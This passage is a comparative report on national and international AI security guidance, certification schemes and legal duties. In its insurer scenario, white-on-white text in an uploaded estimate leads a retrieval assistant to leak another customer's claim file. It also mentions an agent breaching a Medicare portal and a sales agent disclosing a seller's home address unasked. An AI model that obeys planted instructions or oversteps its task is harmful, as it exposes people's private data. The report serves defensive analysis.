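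One argument for the claim is that some agencies have not finished putting basic security measures in place. The Australian National Audit Office has criticised agencies over required Essential Eight measures in past reviews, according to iTnews. An agency that takes a month to install a patch would gain little from a longer list of flaws. ASD's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* likewise notes that finding vulnerabilities does not improve security on its own.

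In its July update on harnesses, ASD added a second argument, that a capable harness with mid-tier models can achieve results comparable to those of the best models. It refers to results on benchmarks such as CyberGym but gives no scores. One of its main examples is Microsoft's MDASH system, which helped researchers find flaws in Windows. MDASH runs more than 100 agents on several frontier models, so its results support the view that the harness matters but do not show that weaker models are enough. ASD consulted Microsoft, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI on the update, and all four supply harnesses that it lists.

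The best opposing evidence comes from Mozilla, which fixed 271 flaws found by Claude Mythos in a single release of the Firefox browser. ASD describes this as an order-of-magnitude increase over earlier AI-assisted efforts. A defender using an older model might have missed many of those flaws, which an attacker with a newer one might then have found. The comparison is inconclusive, because Mozilla may also have improved its methods or spent more on the search.

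ASD's own position has also moved beyond the basics. On 30 April it said that organisations would need more than good fundamentals and should consider using AI to protect their systems. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet reached a similar conclusion in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, which followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal. The department calls the fundamentals essential but wants greater use of AI in cyber defence to complement them. Neither ASD nor the review requires this AI to be the strongest available.

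For software that agencies buy, the claim is fairly convincing. An agency that promptly updates Firefox benefits from Mozilla's work without access to Claude Mythos. Its protection still depends on someone having used a strong model, so ASD's advice to ask vendors how they use AI to find and fix flaws is important.

The claim is weaker for software that agencies write themselves. No outside vendor is likely to search a department's benefits portal for flaws, but an attacker with a strong model might. To test whether it needs access to a stronger model, the department could search an old version of the portal with twenty known flaws, first using a mid-tier model in a good harness and then using the strongest model it can obtain. If the stronger model finds several flaws that the other misses, the department has a good reason to use it on the current version.

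Like ASD, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that organisations strengthen their defences before deploying AI, but it says they should finish the first step within months. An agency with a large public portal of its own may not be able to wait until the medium term to use AI. It could do both steps at once, with one team speeding up patching while another uses AI to check the portal's code, provided it has enough staff to fix what the second team finds.

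## Threats and controls compared with European and US documents

Organisations in Europe and the United States were studying defences against the same attacks while agencies in Singapore, Australia and Japan were writing their advice. The closest European counterparts to that advice are a British code of practice and the European standard that grew out of it. In the United States, NIST has published a taxonomy of attacks and is preparing two sets of advice on protecting AI systems. By early December 2026 the European standard was complete, but neither of NIST's two sets had got beyond a preliminary draft.

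### The British code and the ETSI standard

The UK's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* has thirteen principles. The UK government commissioned John Sotiropoulos of the IT company Kainos to write an implementation guide for it. The guide applies the code to four kinds of organisation, including one that builds a chatbot on a supplier's language model, much as the electricity company did. In the guide, "regularly" can mean anything from continuously for a high-risk system to once a year for a low-risk one.

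The government intended the code to become the basis of a global standard at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI first published it in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* described thirteen core principles that expand into 72 "trackable" ones. In December 2025 ETSI adopted the text as a full European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

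The ETSI standard covers systems that use deep neural networks, including generative AI, but not systems that academics build only for research. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The table counts a provision under "shall" if it contains at least one requirement.

| Stage | Principles | Provisions | With "shall" | With "should" only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1–4 | 26 | 18 | 8 |
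| Secure development | 5–9 | 31 | 22 | 9 |
| Secure deployment | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11–12 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 72 | 49 | 23 |

Nearly four-fifths of the provisions concern design and development, and fewer cover a system once it is running. For example, an operator must log what users and the system do, but analysing the logs for signs of an attack is only recommended, so a company could comply without reading them until something goes wrong.

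### NIST's taxonomy, overlays and profile

Of NIST's three documents, the taxonomy names and classifies attacks, the overlays select controls for particular kinds of AI system, and the profile helps an organisation set priorities.

| Document | Latest text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack taxonomy, AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Final; NIST is taking comments on a draft successor until 18 December |
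| Control overlays for SP 800-53 | January 2026 | Annotated outline for one of the planned overlays |
| Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 | December 2025 | Preliminary draft; NIST is reviewing comments |

An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the overlay project therefore changed its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS. Documents already published keep their old wording, so anyone searching for them may find either set of terms. The controls still cover ordinary systems as well as exceptionally capable models, and one of the project's five use cases is an assistant built on a language model.

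*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy, classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the lifecycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also describes ways to mitigate the attacks. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of the next edition under the same title (Hamin and four co-authors, 2026). NIST (2026) said in its announcement that the draft focuses on attacks on AI agents and has a separate index for them.

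SP 800-53 is NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. An overlay is a set of these controls adapted to one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) issued an outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify rather than generate text. Its two examples are a system that predicts when machines will fail and one that screens job applicants.

NIST develops an overlay in three steps. It matches the attacks and mitigations in the taxonomy with controls in the catalogue, identifies the controls an organisation probably has already, and adapts the rest to the use case. The outline gives eleven controls as examples and proposes 48 more. NIST would keep the existing wording of all eleven and add an explanation of how each applies to AI. The explanation for the least privilege control, for instance, covers the access rights of models and data pipelines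 as well as those of people.

This approach saves work for organisations that already use the catalogue. It suits others less well, because NIST assumes for now that organisations already have its standard set of controls for systems of moderate importance. A small insurer without those controls would have to put them in place first.

NIST planned to publish a full draft of the predictive overlay by June 2026. In May, NIST's Victoria Pillitteri said it would arrive that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). The project page, last updated on 20 October, still has only the outline and an earlier concept paper. Overlays for generative AI, developers and agents are due to follow in that order, and NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

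Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' (2025) *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* is less detailed. It proposes how to prioritise the 106 outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework for three subjects: securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Like ASD's advice, it is broad, and only the part on securing AI systems is comparable with CSA's Guidelines or MIC's. It does not define AI, and its examples include search engines and hand-written expert systems.

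NIST's project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, records three online working sessions on the draft in April and May 2026. At a workshop in January, participants asked for consistent terms for AI and raised the problem of keeping the profile stable over time, according to NIST's summary.

### Which attacks each set of documents covers

In the next table, "Controls" means that the documents link an attack to at least one protective measure. "Named" means that they mention the attack, or state that systems should be able to withstand it, but give no measure. "Absent" means that they do not mention the attack, although a general security measure might still help against it.

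The Singapore column combines CSA's 2024 documents and its addendum on agents. The Australian column covers the *Information security manual*, *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* and the May 2026 guide to agents. The Japanese column covers MIC's guidelines and annex, and the NIST column combines the taxonomy, its draft successor and the overlay outline.

| Attack | Singapore | Australia | Japan | ETSI | NIST |
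|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Controls | Controls | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| Evasion | Controls | Named | Controls | Named | Controls |
| Extraction or inference | Controls | Controls | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| Direct prompt injection | Controls | Controls | Controls | Named | Controls (taxonomy only) |
| Indirect prompt injection | Controls | Controls (agents) | Controls | Named | Controls (taxonomy only) |
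| Denial of service | Controls | Controls | Controls | Absent | Controls |
| Compromised supplier or model | Controls | Controls | Controls | Controls | Controls |
| Misuse of an agent's tools | Controls | Controls | Absent | Absent | Controls (draft) |

All five include poisoning, theft through queries and compromised suppliers among the threats. These attacks predate chatbots, and some of the defences, such as checking where a file came from, are familiar to any security team.

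The documents differ most on prompt injection. The ETSI standard mentions it once, in the introduction, as one of the risks that set AI apart from other software, and none of the 72 provisions uses the term. The standard requires developers and operators to build systems that withstand adversarial attacks, but does not explain how. Its definition of such an attack, a specially crafted input that causes errors or unintended outcomes, is broad enough to include prompt injection. MIC, by contrast, treats prompt injection as one of its two priority threats and describes measures for the model, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the answer.

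The ETSI standard does not mention denial of service, MIC's other priority. It suggests limiting how often customers can query a model, but as a defence against copying and poisoning. Such a limit would not stop a few requests that each need a lot of computation. The UK government's guide lists denial of service as a threat, along with prompt injection and "excessive agency", where an AI system does more than its intended task. Someone who reads only the standard will miss these threats, so the guide is worth reading alongside it.

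ETSI's requirement to assess threats does not go out of date when attackers invent a new attack. This matters because ETSI cannot revise a European standard every three months, as ASD does its manual. CSA dealt with the problem of keeping guidance current by putting its controls in a separate document. ETSI has done something similar with TR 104 128, a guide with examples of how to implement the standard.

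Japan's guidance covers evasion most thoroughly, and MIC's annex includes methods for detecting altered pictures. ASD's *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence* describes the attack, but the AI controls in ASD's manual mainly cover models in general, language-model applications and agents. An Australian agency that uses cameras to read number plates would find more specific help in the Japanese annex, but would need someone who can read Japanese.

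MIC deliberately left agents out, and ETSI does not mention them, but both texts contain a control that a company could apply to an agent. MIC recommends limiting the permissions of the program that coordinates a model's work, and ETSI requires that an AI system get only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. Neither text helps with memory poisoning or with one agent deceiving another.

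NIST's column looks nearly complete because its taxonomy is so broad, but the mitigations in the taxonomy are research findings that an organisation still has to turn into controls. NIST intends its overlays to do this, and so far it has outlined only the one for predictive AI. For the electricity company's assistant, NIST describes the attacks well but does not yet provide a finished list of controls.

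### How exact the controls are

ASD's control on storing models is exact, because a model's format either can run code or cannot. ETSI has a few similarly exact provisions, such as the requirement that developers release cryptographic hashes for model components they make available to others.

Other ETSI provisions set a goal without specifying a method. The clearest example is the requirement to build systems that withstand adversarial attacks, which developers of language models cannot meet literally. ASD holds that prompt injection cannot be fixed, and ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will keep a higher level of risk even with controls in place. An assessor would have to read "withstand" as limiting the damage to an acceptable level, which the standard does not define.

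MIC explains how to label retrieved documents, restrict a database to certain rows and round off word probabilities, but it does not specify how many attacks a system should resist. CSA's principles are broader, and its Companion Guide and addendum add controls that an owner can choose from.

Unlike the others, NIST's catalogue has many controls with blanks, called organisation-defined parameters, for values such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. An overlay can suggest values for these. Among the eleven examples in the January outline, NIST would suggest a value only for the control on vulnerability scanning. If later drafts suggested more values, a company could compare its own choices with published figures, which it cannot do with the rate limits that ASD, MIC and ETSI recommend.

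### "Shall", "should" and "consider"

The ETSI standard uses the strongest language of the five. A company that claims to conform to it must meet every requirement that applies, whereas a company that follows CSA's Guidelines may only have to "consider" a measure. MIC recommends measures and leaves the choice to the reader. ASD describes its controls as if they were already in place, for instance that an application filters its output, and an agency decides which ones apply.

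Mandatory wording matters less when the duty is vague. Under ETSI's standard, organisations "shall" require all staff to maintain awareness of the latest AI-related threats. It would be hard to show whether a company with 3,000 employees had done this. A company that followed CSA's milder advice to complete a checklist would produce more evidence.

ETSI recommends that developers and operators build in the means for human oversight ("should"), but if they rely on oversight to control a risk, it requires them to design, test and maintain technical measures that make it work ("shall"). A bank that relies on its officers to approve each new account would therefore have to give them a screen that shows the evidence and check that they can use it.

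The standard also recommends, but does not require, independent testing. Operators must test a system before they deploy it, but they can use their own staff. The electricity company could meet the requirement by having the team that built the assistant test it.

### Who has to act

The documents divide responsibility differently, so the same company can have several titles.

| Documents | Who should act | The electricity company's role |
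|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The system owner, with its developers and security team | System owner |
| Australia (manual) | The organisation that develops or runs the system | The same, if it chose to apply the manual |
| Japan | Developers and providers | Mainly a provider, and a developer when it trains the model further |
| ETSI | Developers, system operators and data custodians | All three |
| NIST (overlays) | Organisations that use or adapt AI, with a separate volume for developers | A user that adapts a model |

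ETSI defines a data custodian as whoever controls permissions to data and maintains its integrity, a role with no exact counterpart in the other texts. At the electricity company, this might be the manager of the customer records. ETSI requires developers to include custodians from their own organisation when deciding what data a system needs, and it requires custodians to ensure that the system's use suits the sensitivity of its training data. The manager could then object before the company trained the assistant on customers' complaints, when the plan would still be easy to change.

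The ETSI standard also says that a developer who cannot remove a risk must tell the system operator, who must tell the users. CSA asks the system owner to accept the remaining risk or reduce it further, and MIC avoids assigning responsibility for threats. ETSI's rule gives the electricity company a reason to demand information from its supplier. It is less helpful to customers, who can do little except stop using the assistant if they are warned that it may be open to prompt injection.

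Two ETSI provisions seem poorly suited to consumers. ETSI counts members of the public who use an AI system as "end-users" and requires them, along with companies, to protect sensitive data such as training data. A customer asking an AI system about a bill has no access to that data. ETSI also requires operators to tell end-users before updating a model. A company that rents a model through an interface may not know about an update until the supplier has made it, so its contract would need to require advance notice.

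### What an outsider could check

Some of ETSI's requirements produce evidence that anyone can see without access to a company's systems. A customer can look for the company's published policy on reporting vulnerabilities, read its explanation of how it uses people's data, and note whether it announced a change of model. An outsider can also test ASD's control on confidence scores with a query.

An operator that uses a poorly documented model must assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and write down its reasons for using the model and share them with users. CSA's supply chain guideline would let the owner manage the risk in another way without keeping such a record.

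Only an assessor with access to the company's internal information can check most of the other requirements. For example, a customer cannot tell whether the company keeps a full inventory of its AI assets or has tested its incident response plan.

The UK government's guide does not explain how to verify that an organisation meets each provision, on the grounds that standards bodies have a separate process for this. ETSI has since referred users of its standard to TS 104 216, a specification for assessing conformity. CSA and MIC have published no equivalent for their own guidelines. In Australia, assessors examine systems against the manual and can judge the AI controls in the same way as the rest.

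Organisations that already use SP 800-53 may find NIST's overlays the easiest to check, because the overlays keep the numbers and wording of its controls. The profile is harder to check because Megas and colleagues let each organisation set its own priorities, so two companies could follow it and address quite different outcomes. NIST describes the controls in SP 800-53 as generally more detailed than profiles and more closely tied to implementation.

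### A poisoned document at an insurer

To see the differences, suppose a car insurer has an assistant that answers policyholders' questions about their claims. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, drawing on a store of policy terms, repair estimates and claim files. Garages upload their estimates through a web form, and the system adds them to the store automatically.

An attacker who holds a cheap policy with an insurer poses as a garage and uploads an estimate. In white text on a white background, he includes an instruction for the insurer's assistant to also fetch claim file 48213 and include it in the answer whenever someone asks about windscreen cover. He then logs in as a customer and asks about windscreens. The system finds the estimate and passes it to the model, which follows the hidden instruction and requests the file. The answer contains another customer's address, injuries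 and bank details.

The attack succeeded because a stranger could add a document to the store, the model treated text in a document as an instruction, the assistant could open every customer's file, and nothing checked the answer. Each set of documents addresses some of these weaknesses.

| Documents | What the insurer should have done beforehand | How the attack might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
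| Singapore | Use trusted sources; trace untrusted uploads to the point where the assistant shows a claim file, and add a control there | The insurer marks uploads from garages as trusted |
| Australia | Set fine-grained permissions, restrict sensitive data by role and filter answers | The insurer gives all policyholders the same role, with access to the same files |
| Japan | Restrict who can add documents, check and label them, limit each user's access and check answers | The insurer follows MIC's shorter list for public chatbots, which omits permissions |
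| ETSI | Assess the threats, grant only necessary permissions, protect sensitive data and test before launch | The insurer decides that the assistant needs every file because any customer may ask about a claim |
| NIST | Use the taxonomy to identify the attack, then choose controls on access, inputs and outputs from SP 800-53 | The insurer waits for the overlay on generative AI |

MIC's advice fits the case best. Its example of an internal chatbot with a document store covers both the planted document and the excessive access. An insurer that followed it would have stopped unknown garages from adding files and tied each claim file to the customer entitled to see it. MIC's other example would have misled the insurer, because it is a public chatbot with no private documents to protect.

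CSA's addendum is for agents, and this assistant only looks things up, but taint tracing would still work. The team would mark the upload form as a source that outsiders can influence and follow its contents into the model. It would then see that the model could request any claim file after reading an outsider's text. This result depends on marking the form correctly. If the insurer has worked with its garages for years, someone may well label their estimates as trusted, even though the form does not verify that the sender is a real garage.

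ASD's control on treating retrieved content as untrusted describes this attack almost exactly, but ASD wrote it for agents, so the insurer would have to apply it by choice or rely on the more general controls. Restricting access by role stops policyholders from reading staff records, but it doesn't stop them from reading each other's records unless the insurer also uses the fine-grained permissions that ASD recommends in a different control.

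Under the ETSI standard, an insurer that claimed conformity would have had to assess the assistant's permissions, and an assessor could ask to see the result. The weakness is the phrase "as required for functionality". It is better read as allowing access to one customer's claims at a time, but a careless team could conclude that the assistant requires access to all claims because any customer might ask about one. ETSI also requires checks on data and inputs "when designing the model", so it is unclear whether the checks cover an estimate that arrives a year after launch. Its definition of data poisoning mentions only training datasets, so it does not cover the document store.

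The insurer could have found suitable controls in NIST's catalogue without waiting for an overlay. The January outline proposes controls for predictive AI that enforce access restrictions, limit inputs to trusted sources and approved formats, and filter outputs. These would also apply to this assistant, but the insurer lacks NIST's judgement about which ones matter most for a language model.

The most valuable protection in this case is the kind of database limit that MIC describes. When the attacker logs in, the database should release only the files for his own policy, whatever the model requests.

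Filtering the answers is less reliable here. A customer who asks about her own claim should see her own address, so the filter can't simply block all addresses. It would have to compare the details in the answer with the identity of the person asking, which is the same job the access limit does, but later and with more room for error.

The limit helps less when the user is a claims handler who is allowed to open thousands of files. ASD's rule for agents, which also takes the current task into account, would reduce this risk. The insurer would still want to keep false information about garages out of the store, because a planted document can make the assistant give wrong answers even if no private file is opened.

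### Who borrowed from whom

European and American documents cite some work from the Asia-Pacific. The UK government's guide lists CSA's Guidelines and Companion Guide as references that can support its advice. ETSI cites ASD's 2023 introduction to AI under three of its thirteen principles, those on awareness, secure design and the supply chain. Megas and colleagues cite Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu of the Japan AI Safety Institute for their guide to known attacks.

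These references do not show which ideas came from where. ETSI's standard does not list CSA's documents among its sources, but the guide to the British code on which the standard was based does. CSA's and ETSI's documents both end with the secure disposal of data and models, a stage missing from the joint guidelines of November 2023. CSA published first, in October 2024, but that does not prove that the British or ETSI took the idea from Singapore. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard that ETSI also cites, already had a retirement stage.

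The three countries' borrowing from US and European guidance is easier to document. CSA drew on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and MIC's subcommittee reviewed it. ASD and its partners took the lifecycle in *AI Data Security* from the same framework. The British-led guidelines of 2023 influenced both CSA and MIC. They are also one of the two main sources of the ETSI standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, and ETSI cites them under seven principles. The ETSI standard therefore builds on a text that ASD, CSA and two Japanese bodies had already signed.

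OWASP has had even wider influence. ETSI refers to the OWASP AI Exchange under ten of its thirteen principles, and CSA and MIC both used OWASP's lists of threats.

All five sets of documents draw on a small number of shared sources, so their common recommendations to check suppliers or restrict permissions are not five independent findings. A gap in one of those sources can also carry over into the documents that draw on it. The joint guidelines of 2023 mention prompt injection once, as an example, and the ETSI standard, published two years later, also mentions it once. CSA, ASD and MIC filled this gap in their own guidance.

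Shared sources can also be out of date. The standard ETSI adopted in December 2025 refers to the 2023 edition of NIST's taxonomy, although Vassilev and colleagues had published a new edition nine months earlier. ETSI lists the taxonomy only as further reading, so the old reference does not change any requirement. But a developer who uses it for help with threat modelling will start from an older account of the attacks, and should look up the current edition instead.

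## Voluntary adoption, certification and legal duties

A private company can ignore almost all the advice from CSA, ASD and MIC without breaking a law. Companies tend to follow it when a customer asks for a certificate, a regulator expects compliance, or a contract or statute requires it. Singapore relies heavily on certificates and Japan on cooperation and government purchasing, while Australia puts the firmest duties on its own government agencies. The European Union has made AI security a legal requirement for some systems but postponed the date it takes effect. The United States works mainly through rules for federal agencies and their contractors.

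### Singapore's certification marks

CSA runs two certification schemes for organisations. The Cyber Essentials mark covers basic measures for those with little security expertise, and the Cyber Trust mark suits those with larger or riskier digital operations. CSA added AI, cloud services and operational technology to both in April 2025 (CSA, 2025).

Under CSA's *Cyber Essentials mark* (2025), a company that wants AI security on its certificate must list the AI tools its staff use, including free ones. The list is meant to expose "shadow AI", which employees use without approval. The company must also record what data goes into its AI tools and what comes out of the main ones. It must consider what harm a leak of the inputs could do, check inputs and outputs for manipulation, and control what staff enter into public tools. An applicant must meet every requirement to pass, but scanning a new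 AI tool for malicious code is optional.

These rules would help an accounting firm whose staff paste clients' letters into a chatbot. They would help the electricity company less, because CSA assumes that Cyber Essentials applicants generally use other firms' AI models rather than train their own.

AI security is also an optional part of the certificate. An applicant chooses at least one of four areas: ordinary cybersecurity, cloud, operational technology and AI. The electricity company could therefore earn the mark without anyone assessing the security of its assistant as an AI system. A customer who cares about the assistant has to read the certificate's statement of scope to see whether it includes AI. Even if it does, the certificate covers the organisation's practices and not the assistant itself, since CSA does not intend the mark for certifying products.

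CSA lists 25 publications it consulted for the Cyber Essentials standard. The list includes GovTech's security playbook for language models and Australia's Essential Eight, but not CSA's own *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems*. A Cyber Essentials certificate is therefore weak evidence that a company has followed the Guidelines.

Applicants for the more demanding Cyber Trust mark work through risk scenarios, including one in which an attacker injects malicious prompts into the organisation's language model. The mark has five tiers, each covering between 10 and 22 areas of security. According to CSA's *Certification for the Cyber Trust mark*, the certificate lasts three years, and an independent assessor checks every year whether the measures are in place and working. A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts two years.

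CSA has appointed 13 certification bodies for Cyber Trust. Twelve of them can assess AI security, so a company that wants an AI assessment should have little trouble finding an assessor. Only six can assess operational technology.

Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Boo (2025) reported in *S'pore cyber-related trust marks enhanced to meet emerging risks* that the technology firm Ascent Solutions expected to pay about S$10,000 for consultants and auditors to renew its Cyber Trust mark. Grants had covered almost 70% of the cost of its first certification, but the firm was willing to renew without them because the mark had helped its business. For small companies and non-profits seeking their first Cyber Trust certificate, CSA now contributes up to S$2,250 for ordinary cybersecurity and up to S$450 more for AI.

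### When the marks become compulsory

Singapore has begun to require the Cyber Trust mark from organisations whose failure could harm many others. MDDI's *CSA to Raise Cybersecurity Standards for Critical Information Infrastructure Owners (Factsheet)* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, sets these deadlines:

| Organisation | Requirement | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of critical information infrastructure | Cyber Trust tier 5, the highest, for their other business systems | End of 2027 |
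| Auditors of that infrastructure | Cyber Trust mark for their own business systems | End of 2026 |
| Licensed firms that provide penetration testing or security monitoring | Cyber Trust tier 3 | 31 December 2026 |

If CSA had designated the electricity company's grid controls as critical, the company would need a tier 5 certificate for the systems that support the rest of its business. These systems could include its customer assistant. However, MDDI does not specify that the certificate must cover AI security, so the company might be able to meet the deadline with a certificate that leaves AI security out.

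CSA is also considering requiring companies that handle sensitive data to hold one of the marks before they can get a licence or bid for government contracts. *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How for SG Cyber Safe* (Tan, 2025) describes plans under which technology suppliers to small businesses would need at least a Cyber Essentials mark to get on the government's pre-approved list. CSA and IMDA have written a version for these suppliers, according to CSA's *Certification for the Cyber Essentials Mark*.

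In July 2026 Singapore tightened its rules for critical services again, in response to attackers who use AI. Berita Harian's *Singapura perketat kawal selia AI ancaman siber* (2026) reported that the rules require board involvement and specialised detection tools. These duties concern the operators' defences in general, not the security of the AI systems they run.

### Banks and testing firms in Singapore

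The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates financial institutions, expects them to keep strict controls over suppliers that handle customer data and to reassess those controls regularly, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore vendors may need to obtain cybersecurity certifications*. This applies to any such supplier, whether it provides a bank's chatbot or prints its statements.

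MAS issues binding notices and non-binding guidelines. Breaking a notice is an offence. A bank that ignores a guideline commits no offence, but MAS can consider this when it judges how risky the bank is. In November 2025 MAS consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk. Such guidelines can have more practical force than CSA's, because MAS supervises banks continuously and CSA has no similar relationship with an ordinary company that adopts a chatbot.

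In January 2026, IMDA published a governance framework for AI agents that Inside Privacy describes as non-binding. It followed with two practical measures on 14 October. The first was a starter kit for testing agents before deployment, with four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. More than 20 industry participants contributed, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

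The kit tells testers to examine everything an agent does during a task as well as the result. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent that, while handling an online sale, shared the seller's home address with a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. A test that checked only whether the agent had found a buyer could have counted this as a success.

The second measure was an accreditation programme for testing firms, run by the AI Verify Foundation. The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. The foundation assesses a firm's technical, operational and financial condition and accredits it for one year, only for particular kinds of testing. A buyer should check that the firm's accreditation covers the kind of system it wants tested. Accreditation applies to the firm and not to the systems it tests, so an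 agent may have been tested by an accredited firm and failed.

### Japan's AI law and government purchasing

Japan's AI Promotion Act sets no security requirements for companies. Parliament passed the Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It is mainly meant to encourage AI research and use. Businesses that use AI must cooperate with government measures, and the government can study cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights and then advise businesses. The Act contains no penalties for businesses that don't comply.

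Suppose the electricity company's assistant disclosed one customer's bills to another. Under the Act, officials could ask what had happened and advise the company to adopt MIC's limits on database access, but they could not fine it for refusing. They would have more power under Japan's personal information law, which requires companies to protect personal data and allows the privacy regulator to issue orders. That law would apply whether or not the leak involved AI.

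Government purchasing gives suppliers a commercial reason to improve. In May 2025 Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline for ministries that buy or use generative AI. Under it, each ministry appoints a chief AI officer, and staff judge a project's risk by factors such as who will use the system, whether it handles confidential data and whether an official checks its answers. Staff also use checklists to choose suppliers and draft contracts.

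Cloud services have to meet a separate test. Ministries normally buy them from ISMAP, a register of services whose security controls an outside auditor has examined. ISMAP covers cloud security in general, so a registered service could still be vulnerable to prompt injection. A ministry that wanted protection against it could write measures from MIC's technical guidelines into the contract.

### Agencies and businesses in Australia

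Australian government policy requires federal agencies to apply the *Information security manual* according to risk. A separate policy that took effect in December 2025 requires them to phase in registers and impact assessments for certain uses of AI. Most businesses are not required to follow ASD's advice on AI.

Businesses still have general legal duties that cover their AI systems. The Privacy Act requires many of them to take reasonable steps to protect personal information, and the financial regulator requires banks and insurers to maintain information security that matches the threats they face. Operators of certain critical infrastructure must follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. They may choose the Essential Eight, which contains no AI controls, so an electricity network could comply without doing anything specific about its AI systems.

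In September 2024 the Australian government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including testing and human oversight. Its National AI Plan of December 2025, released less than a year before the Medicare breach became public, dropped that approach in favour of existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The systems must resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampered pre-trained components, evasion attacks, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. A provider that breaks these rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever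 is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies.

"High-risk" has a specific legal meaning. It covers AI systems that help control the electricity supply as safety components and systems that decide who gets certain public benefits. It generally does not cover a chatbot that explains electricity bills. Article 15 therefore does not apply to many of the systems that CSA and MIC describe in their examples, including most customer assistants.

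The main duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in hiring or public benefits. It has postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as toys and lifts, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

Harmonised standards are supposed to turn Article 15's general language into specifications. A company does not have to use them, but if it does, regulators presume that it meets the parts of the law that the standards cover. The European Commission gave this work to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, so being a European standard is not enough for ETSI's standard on AI security to provide that presumption. When Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), revised its guide to Article 15 in December 2025, the harmonised standards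 were still awaiting approval.

AESIA's guide is non-binding and covers providers and the organisations that deploy their systems. A company first lists the system's components and the people who handle them, then looks for weaknesses, chooses controls and reviews them periodically. This is close to CSA's method. The guide also includes denial of service and side-channel attacks, which Article 15 does not name, and AESIA warns companies not to treat its list of threats as complete.

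Under the EU AI Act, providers of most types of high-risk system check their own compliance, without needing outside approval. Singapore's Cyber Trust mark is voluntary for most organisations, but applicants have to satisfy an independent assessor. A buyer may therefore learn more from a voluntary certificate that covers AI than from a provider's own declaration under a binding law. The EU's advantage is that a market authority can demand the provider's documents and punish a false declaration.

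Since August 2025, separate EU rules have required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the physical infrastructure behind them, and to report serious incidents to the European authorities without undue delay.

### Federal rules and contracts in the United States

By law, US federal agencies must follow NIST's security standards for their information systems. Those standards direct agencies to the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls, and AI systems go through the same process as other systems, such as payroll. Once NIST finishes its AI overlays, agencies will be able to use them within this process, but publication alone will not make an overlay compulsory.

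In April 2025 the White House budget office issued two memoranda on AI. One required agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. Agencies had to stop using systems that did not comply unless an official granted a waiver. The other directed agencies buying AI to write contracts that protect government data and prevent suppliers from using non-public data to train commercial models without consent.

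Suppliers face further rules when they sell to the US government. A cloud service that handles federal data generally needs FedRAMP authorisation. The Defense Department began phasing in its contractor certification, CMMC, in November 2025. Contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 requirements, and many need an outside assessment. These requirements protect the information on a contractor's systems but include no specific test of whether its AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in a document.

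In the 2026 defence budget law, the US Congress told the Defense Department to develop a security framework for AI and build it into contractors' obligations. The framework would not apply to companies that never sell to the federal government.

The table summarises the main route in each place.

| Place | Who has a duty | What happens if they ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Owners of critical infrastructure, their auditors, licensed security firms and financial institutions | Loss of a licence or action by a regulator, depending on the rule |
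| Japan | Businesses, which must cooperate with government measures | Advice, but no penalty under the AI Promotion Act |
| Australia | Federal agencies | Questions from auditors, ministers and parliament |
| European Union | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Fines |
| United States | Federal agencies and their contractors | An agency may have to stop using a system; a contractor may lose work |

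### What anyone has measured

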